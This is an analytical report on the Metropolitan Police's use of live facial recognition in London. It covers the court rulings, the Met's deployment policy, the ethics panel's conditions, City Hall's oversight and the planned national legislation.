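The investigative unit Liberty Investigates reported in December 2025 that police watchlists included children as young as 12. Figures from the Met showed an average of 105 under-18s on each of its lists, but the force could not give the total number of children. Garbett infers that there may have been thousands, which does not follow from the average because the same children could appear on several lists. Under the Met's policy, children can be put on watchlists, and officers should give particular thought to their privacy.

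The Met also says LFR helps find missing people, a use that attracts little opposition. Officers told Garbett in 2026 that the lists included no missing people.

Campaigners fear that people will stay away from protests if they expect the police to scan them. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met Commissioner, told the Assembly in November 2025 that the Met had not yet used LFR at a protest and that he "would be nervous about the chilling effects". But he would not rule out using it at a violent protest if intelligence suggested that many wanted people would attend.

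Both sides claim public support. When announcing its annual report, the Met said that 85 per cent of Londoners backed the use of LFR to keep them safe. The BBC's account shows that the survey question was narrower and concerned finding serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reported other polling in which most Londoners had concerns about errors, racial bias, privacy or surveillance, which a person could easily have while still supporting those uses.

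### Bridges and the South Wales rules

The first major legal test of LFR came from outside London, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, when a man backed by Liberty challenged that force's use of it. The High Court ruled in 2019 that LFR interferes with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because it extracts biometric data that uniquely identifies a person, even if the system discards the face almost at once. But it also held that the police had the power to use LFR and had used it lawfully.

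In August 2020 the Court of Appeal disagreed with the last part. The Essex researchers had worried about the requirement that any interference be "in accordance with the law", which judges treat as a test of the quality of the rules. The rules must be public and reasonably foreseeable in their effects, and must not leave so much discretion that the outcome depends on the officer's will rather than the law. South Wales Police failed this test because its documents allowed the force to add anyone about whom it wanted intelligence to a watchlist, and gave no criteria for where the cameras could go. The court also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. This breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups.

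The claimant's lawyers argued for much tighter limits, such as restricting watchlists to serious criminals at large and using the cameras only where police had reason to think a wanted person might be, but neither court thought the law required these. The Court of Appeal also rejected the argument that LFR was disproportionate. It found that the effect on a person who only walked past was negligible, and that this effect did not carry more weight because thousands of others walked past too.

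Under Bridges, police forces could therefore use facial recognition lawfully by writing down who could be on the watchlist and where the cameras could go.

### The stop at London Bridge

Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black Londoner, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people out of violence. On 23 February 2024 he walked past live facial recognition (LFR) cameras near London Bridge station, and police stopped him because the system matched him with his brother. The brother was wanted for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson.

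The officers doubted they had the right man, but they questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He proved who he was with a photograph of his passport on his phone. Garbett says this took 30 minutes. The Essex researchers had seen officers defer to an alert in much the same way five years earlier.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued in May 2024. The Met had already decided to review its policy, and it conceded that some of the wording could suggest a more permissive approach than it intended. It published a replacement on 11 September 2024. That December the parties agreed to end the part of the claim about the old policy, on terms that included a payment to Thompson. No court has ruled on whether the policy in force when officers stopped him was lawful.

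The new policy permits LFR for three purposes only:

- **Hotspots.** These are areas 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Places where missing people are likely to be also qualify.
- **Protective security.** The Met may use LFR to protect critical national infrastructure, or public events where intelligence points to a threat. It did so at Heathrow for a few hours in November 2025, and around Carnival that August.
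- **Specific intelligence.** The Met may look for a particular person whom it has reason to expect at a particular place.

Each purpose has its own rules on who may be on the watchlist. A senior officer must also decide that the deployment is proportionate, and must refuse it if a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim.

### Why the claim failed

Thompson and Carlo continued their case against the new policy, but the High Court dismissed it on 21 April 2026. They accepted that the Met had the power to use LFR but argued that the hotspot rule limited locations so little that officers could choose almost any crowded place in London. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, calculated for them that the policy allowed cameras in 85 per cent of London, or 62 per cent on a method that counted only roads and paths. The figures are this high because one quarter of an area can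 qualify on its crime rate and a different quarter on rising crime, and the Met can also put cameras on routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot.

Holgate and Farbey refused to admit the calculation as evidence. They reasoned that a rule can be clear or arbitrary however much of a city it covers, and that what matters is whether rules or whims decide where the cameras go. They also accepted the Met's evidence that it does not choose places for their crowds. Its cameras detected about 97 faces a minute at Westfield in Shepherd's Bush, but only nine at Thornton Heath. The judges found that the limits on purpose, watchlist and location worked together with the proportionality check, and left nothing like the gaps in South Wales. The claimants had not named any missing safeguard.

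The judges' reasoning is weak on how the length of a watchlist affects innocent passers-by. Police can put some people, such as those wanted by the courts, on a hotspot watchlist even if they have no connection to the area. The judges thought this did not matter to passers-by, because adding names does not make the scan more intrusive for them. But the NPL results, which the judgment cites, show that a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false matches. At today's error rates the extra risk to any one person is tiny, and considering it would probably not have changed the result.

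The ruling is narrower than Rowley suggested when he called it a "significant and important victory for public safety" in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The claimants did not argue that the Met's use of LFR was disproportionate, which would have required the court to weigh its benefits against its intrusion. Nor did they argue a breach of the public sector equality duty, one of the grounds that had succeeded in Bridges. The judges described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted". They also declined to speculate about where permanent cameras like Croydon's might lead, although fixed cameras are now at the centre of the Met's expansion plans.

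The ruling stands unless a higher court overturns it. It is unclear whether an appeal is under way.

### A national law on the way

Ministers had meanwhile conceded that the existing patchwork of law needed replacing. The Home Office ran its *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. It promised to respond within twelve weeks but took almost nine months. In the meantime the government praised the technology and promised police in England and Wales 40 more LFR vans, so the new law was never likely to be a ban.

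On 4 November 2026 the government announced in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that it will legislate for new safeguards and set up an independent watchdog to oversee how police use current and future technologies of this kind. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the rules will go into a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales, and businesses will get a separate code. A private estate like King's Cross would therefore come under different rules from the police. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who now oversees this field, supports the plan but wants Parliament to spell out the safeguards.

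Until a law is in force, the most detailed rules for LFR in London are those the Met wrote for itself in September 2024, and the Met can rewrite them. It promised on its website to publish an updated version by March 2026. In mid-November the promise was still on the page, with a note that the existing documents remained in force during the review.

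## Has City Hall held the Met to its ethics panel's conditions?

The Met had used live facial recognition (LFR) at only three events when the London Assembly's Oversight Committee wrote to the Mayor, Sadiq Khan, in February 2018. The committee asked him to consider suspending the technology until it had a clear legal framework and MOPAC, his policing office, had carried out "a meaningful consultation process", as Garbett recounts. Khan did not suspend it. He replied that the Met was "working hard to deliver an engagement strategy" and would set up a board to oversee the technology, according to Biometric Update's *London Policing Ethics Panel to review use of facial recognition*. MayorWatch's *Met's use of facial recognition technology to be reviewed* reported that the London Policing Ethics Panel would examine how the Met could use LFR while respecting the public's rights.

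### The panel's advice

The panel had four members, with backgrounds that included medicine, bioethics, law and philosophy. It published its first recommendations after six months' work, and the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel delivers recommendations for use of facial recognition* (2018) lists them. The panel found the legal basis for LFR unclear and wanted the Met to publish its own view of the law before holding another trial. It also asked the Met to:

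- choose trial sites in a way that would not look biased against particular communities;
- explain which questions the trials should answer, and make the information easy to find;
- tell people that it would not treat declining a scan as suspicious;
- set out how it would decide on future use and involve Londoners in those decisions.

Commander Ivan Balhatchet of the Met said that the force had already acted on several of these points and would finish the rest by the end of July. Sophie Linden, then deputy mayor for policing, promised to oversee the work. The earliest legal mandate that Fussey and Murray obtained is dated 23 July 2018, three days after the panel's announcement and three days before the next trial, so the advice on the law probably had some effect. The advice about refusing a scan seems to have had less effect, since half of the people arrested in Romford the following January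 had seemed to avoid the cameras. City Hall nonetheless announced in May 2019 that the Met had incorporated the panel's recommendations.

That announcement, the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019), accompanied the panel's final report. The panel concluded that the ethical problems "do not amount to reasons not to use LFR at all". It also said that even significant benefits to policing should not come "at the expense of valued liberties", a phrase quoted in Big Brother Watch's *Police ethics panel says facial recognition should not be used…* (2019). The panel therefore thought LFR could be acceptable if the police used it carefully enough. Big Brother Watch disagrees because it considers scanning the public inherently disproportionate.

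The panel also surveyed a weighted sample of more than 1,000 Londoners. Just over 57 per cent found police use of LFR acceptable, and about 83 per cent supported using it to find serious offenders. Half thought it would make them feel safer, while more than a third worried about privacy. Young Londoners and those from Black, Asian and Mixed backgrounds were far more likely than others to say they would avoid an event where the police were using it. According to Biometric Update's *Ethics panel sets criteria for London police use of live facial recognition*, just under half expected the technology to lead to more data collection on some groups than on others. Balhatchet welcomed the majority's support but accepted, in Police Professional's *New framework sets out conditions for facial recognition deployment*, that views "vary amongst different community groups".

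The panel said the police should deploy LFR only if they could meet five conditions:

1. The overall benefits to public safety outweigh any potential public distrust.
2. Evidence shows that using LFR will not generate gender or racial bias in policing operations.
3. The police assess and authorise each deployment as necessary and proportionate for a specific purpose.
4. Operators have training in the risks and understand that they are accountable.
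5. Both the Met and MOPAC develop strict guidelines that balance the benefits against the intrusion.

It added 14 questions for the Met to consider before trialling any new technology.

### From the promise to the launch

Two independent technical evaluations were under way in May 2019. The panel advised against further trials until the Met had fully reviewed the results and was confident it could meet the conditions. But the Met had already finished its trials, and its next step was ordinary operational use. Linden's promises covered operational use too. In May she said City Hall would make sure the Met addressed the recommendations "before further deployment", and in October, after the King's Cross affair, she repeated that the Met would not deploy the technology again until it had dealt with the conditions.

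In July 2019 the Essex researchers warned that a court might well find the trials unlawful, but in September the High Court upheld South Wales Police's use of LFR. The Court of Appeal later overturned that ruling. In January 2020 the Met announced that it would start using the cameras, and an assistant commissioner said it had "a duty to use new technologies" to keep people safe. The data protection regulator was more guarded and thought that well-governed, targeted use might pass the legal test of strict necessity, according to ITPro's *Met Police facial recognition plans "a breathtaking assault" on rights*.

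The Met did write rules on who can be on a watchlist and how it decides where to use LFR. An undated version of its web page, which describes the testing as finished, refers readers to these Standard Operating Procedures. It is unclear whether the Met, MOPAC or the panel explained publicly, before the cameras went live on 11 February 2020, how the force had dealt with each condition. Linden's promise was also loosely worded, since a police force can address a condition without meeting it.

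Khan told the Assembly in December 2025 that the panel had recently assessed the Met against the five conditions, and that its recommendations now guided his oversight. He did not say in his answer which conditions the Met had satisfied.

### Five conditions, judged on the public evidence

**It has not been shown that the benefits of live facial recognition (LFR) outweigh public distrust, as the panel required.** Public support is fairly solid. 80 per cent of Londoners backed using LFR to identify serious criminals, according to 2022–23 results on the London Datastore, City Hall's data site. Support was 22 percentage points lower among LGBT+ Londoners, eight points lower among people of Mixed ethnicity, six among 15- to 24-year-olds and five among Black Londoners. Support may be weakening. Big Brother Watch's *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026) cites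 a survey in which scepticism had risen by 8 per cent in a year. Jaffer's *‘Proper oversight’ needed for police using facial recognition technology* describes other polling, in which 72 per cent of Londoners wanted the public to have a say in how the police use the technology.

The benefits are harder to establish. According to the BBC, more than a quarter of those arrested in the year to September 2025 were involved in violence against women and girls, and those arrests are a real gain. But the most common offences were theft and related crimes, whereas the survey question concerned serious criminals. The Met says LFR produces more arrests than the same resources could achieve without it, but it does not record the officer hours needed to test this. No one submitted a business case either. Khan told Garbett that this was probably because the spending did not count as new investment and so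 did not require scrutiny. Without a comparison between LFR and other uses of the same resources, nobody can say how much it adds to Londoners' safety or weigh that against the distrust it causes.

The Met has partly satisfied the panel's condition on bias. The National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test is good evidence that the software treats groups alike at the Met's settings, though it came three years after the launch. But the condition covers bias in "policing operations", which includes the choice of watchlists and locations, and the Met has not adequately explained why it deploys the technology more often in wards with a smaller White population than the London average.

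The Met has satisfied the panel's condition on authorisation since September 2024. Its current policy requires a superintendent to authorise each deployment. An inspector may do so in an emergency, but a superintendent must then decide whether the deployment continues. The High Court upheld these rules.

The Met's practice under the old policy was less convincing. At one deployment in July 2024, the watchlist held nearly 50 faces for every face the cameras scanned. If the list was the usual size for the period, only a few hundred people walked past in five hours. Garbett argues that the Met keeps adding names to a standard list instead of choosing people likely to be in the area. A long list casts doubt on a deployment's "specific purpose", though it does not prove that the deployment was disproportionate.

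**The Met has partly met the conditions on training and accountability.** Officers appear to handle false alerts much better than they did in the trials. In the year to September 2025, the system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. Shaun Thompson's stop at London Bridge shows what can happen when an officer defers to a match. Accountability is weaker than training, because officers need not record a stop that follows an alert. Garbett asked whether people who were stopped could have a record, for example to explain why they were late for work, and Khan replied that there was no such requirement.

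The panel's condition on guidelines has been partly met. The Met has published a detailed policy. The panel also wanted strict guidelines from MOPAC, but MOPAC's account of its oversight refers only to the Met's documents. MOPAC may have given the Met detailed requirements in private, but that would do little for public confidence.

### What MOPAC does now

In July 2024, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, now deputy mayor for policing, was leader of Islington council and voted for a motion calling for an immediate stop to LFR in the borough. But at her confirmation hearing that October, she told Assembly members that the police should use such tactics ethically and proportionately, and agreed that the Mayor should not interfere with the Met's operational independence.

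In a letter to Garbett dated 9 April 2026, Comer-Schwartz wrote that City Hall was "satisfied" with the Met's policy documents, internal governance and controls. She said MOPAC's staff oversee the Met by sitting as observers on its Facial Recognition Technology Board, offering support and "critical challenge", and using the ethics panel's work to decide what to look at. Khan has also mentioned meetings with the Commissioner and with the Met's lead for facial recognition, and questioning by the London Policing Board, a scrutiny body that he chairs.

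On bias, she relied on the laboratory's report. The published letter appears to be missing a "not", which reverses the laboratory's finding, but she evidently meant that the report reassured her.

It is difficult to tell how much this challenge changes. Comer-Schwartz gave the Assembly one example in January 2026, saying that MOPAC's review had led the Met to increase the number of pixels in its images and so reduce disproportionality. That would be a useful result if confirmed, but she gave no figures for the improvement.

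The letter also sets out what MOPAC, with the panel's advice, asked of the Home Office in its consultation on a new law. MOPAC supported a legal framework and a new regulator, and proposed:

- an agreed threshold of "serious harm" for the use of intrusive tools;
- national quality standards, with approved ways to test reliability, validity and bias;
- a clear definition of which technologies the law covers, across all law enforcement;
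- robust authorisation, with independent oversight.

The "serious harm" threshold could rule out some of the theft and breach-of-order cases that make up much of the Met's current facial recognition arrests, depending on where ministers drew the line. City Hall was therefore asking the government for a tighter limit while telling Garbett that the existing controls were adequate. These positions are compatible, since a policy can be adequate under a law that still needs improving, but they leave the Met free to carry on in the meantime.

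### The Assembly changes its mind

Garbett's February 2026 report, which prompted the letter, made four recommendations. She said the Met should stop using LFR immediately. She wanted the Mayor and his deputy to press for a law restricting it to the most serious and urgent crimes and banning other uses by public bodies and private companies. She also said the Met should be honest about the true cost, and should publish its assessments of bias for each deployment, covering the watchlist and location as well as the software. The Met told Computer Weekly that the cameras had helped it catch over 1,700 dangerous offenders since January 2024, and that it planned each use around the greatest threats to public safety. City Hall partly met her second recommendation by supporting legislation, but it did not ask for a ban on other uses.

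Garbett had more success in obtaining information. In January 2026 the Met's finance chief told the Assembly that the force had budgeted £763,000 for handheld facial recognition, while the Met stated on its website that it did not use the technology. Garbett pursued the point, and on 26 February Khan confirmed the trial that began in November, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). *Police to trial handheld facial recognition devices* reports that he promised MOPAC and the ethics panel would oversee it.

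Most of her colleagues do not share her view of the cameras. On 2 July 2026 the Assembly voted 14 to 3 for a motion from Emma Best supporting the Met's continued use of LFR, provided it was lawful and transparent. The London Assembly's *Mayor should gauge London Boroughs’ support for Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the full text, which cites the High Court's ruling and the Met's low number of false alerts. Eight years earlier, before that ruling and when the technology was much worse, one of the Assembly's committees had asked the Mayor to consider suspending its use.

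In the motion, members also asked the Mayor and the Commissioner to write to every London borough council to "reassure" them about the technology and find out whether they supported its use in their areas. Garbett's side might have welcomed this request, although it is slightly odd to reassure councils before asking for their views. The Assembly's record of the motion includes the vote but no reply from the Mayor, and it is unclear whether the letters were sent or how the councils answered.

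Two councils had already passed motions against LFR, Newham first and Islington a year and a half later, in July 2024. Newham has since become one of the three boroughs where the Met has used LFR most, and nearly all of the deployments there came after the council's vote. Islington has had only four deployments since 2020. Hammersmith and Fulham, by contrast, has chosen to add the technology to its own cameras. None of these decisions binds the Met, and a letter asking for a council's view would not change that unless the Met agreed to abide by the reply.

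Assembly members have since widened their questions to the Met's other uses of AI. In November 2026 the Budget and Performance Committee wrote about how MOPAC judges whether such tools are value for money, a question that could also apply to LFR. *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* (Jaffer, 2026) reported on the Police and Crime Committee's hearing on AI in policing on 2 December. Anna Cardoso of Liberty told members that freedom of information requests were not producing enough detail about how the police use AI. She said all 43 forces in England and Wales had signed up to a national standard for publishing information about their algorithms in 2023, but few were following it. Benali Hamdache, a Green member, complained that AI in policing still had no proper legislative framework.

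### Is City Hall too weak?

Critics can point out that City Hall depends heavily on what the Met chooses to tell it. This is why Khan gave the Assembly a wrong answer about King's Cross, and when Garbett asked about costs and officer numbers, he largely passed on the Met's refusals. An observer at a board meeting can ask awkward questions but does not make the decision. The ethics panel cannot enforce its advice, Linden never said what would happen if the Met fell short of it, and there is still no obvious consequence if the Met fails a condition.

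There is, however, a good case for keeping politicians at a distance. A Mayor who could order the cameras off one street could presumably order them onto another, perhaps outside a demonstration against City Hall. Politicians' views can also change when they change office, as Comer-Schwartz's did, and the names on a watchlist should not depend on who won the last election. More political control might not reduce surveillance either, given how the Assembly voted in July. On this view, Parliament and the courts should set the limits, and City Hall is right to lobby for a law instead of making its own rules.

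This argument is persuasive for decisions about particular streets, suspects and operations, but much less so as a reason for not knowing what LFR costs. The Mayor sets the Met's budget, and he has been willing to intervene over other technology. Jaffer reports that Khan blocked a two-year deal under which the American company Palantir would have automated intelligence analysis in criminal investigations. The block did not cover all of the Met's work with Palantir, whose UK head told the December hearing that the Met was running a different pilot with the company, on integrity problems within the force. But it shows that City Hall can refuse a contract without telling the police whom to arrest. City Hall could likewise ask the Met to record officer hours and publish an independent evaluation before agreeing to pay for more fixed cameras.
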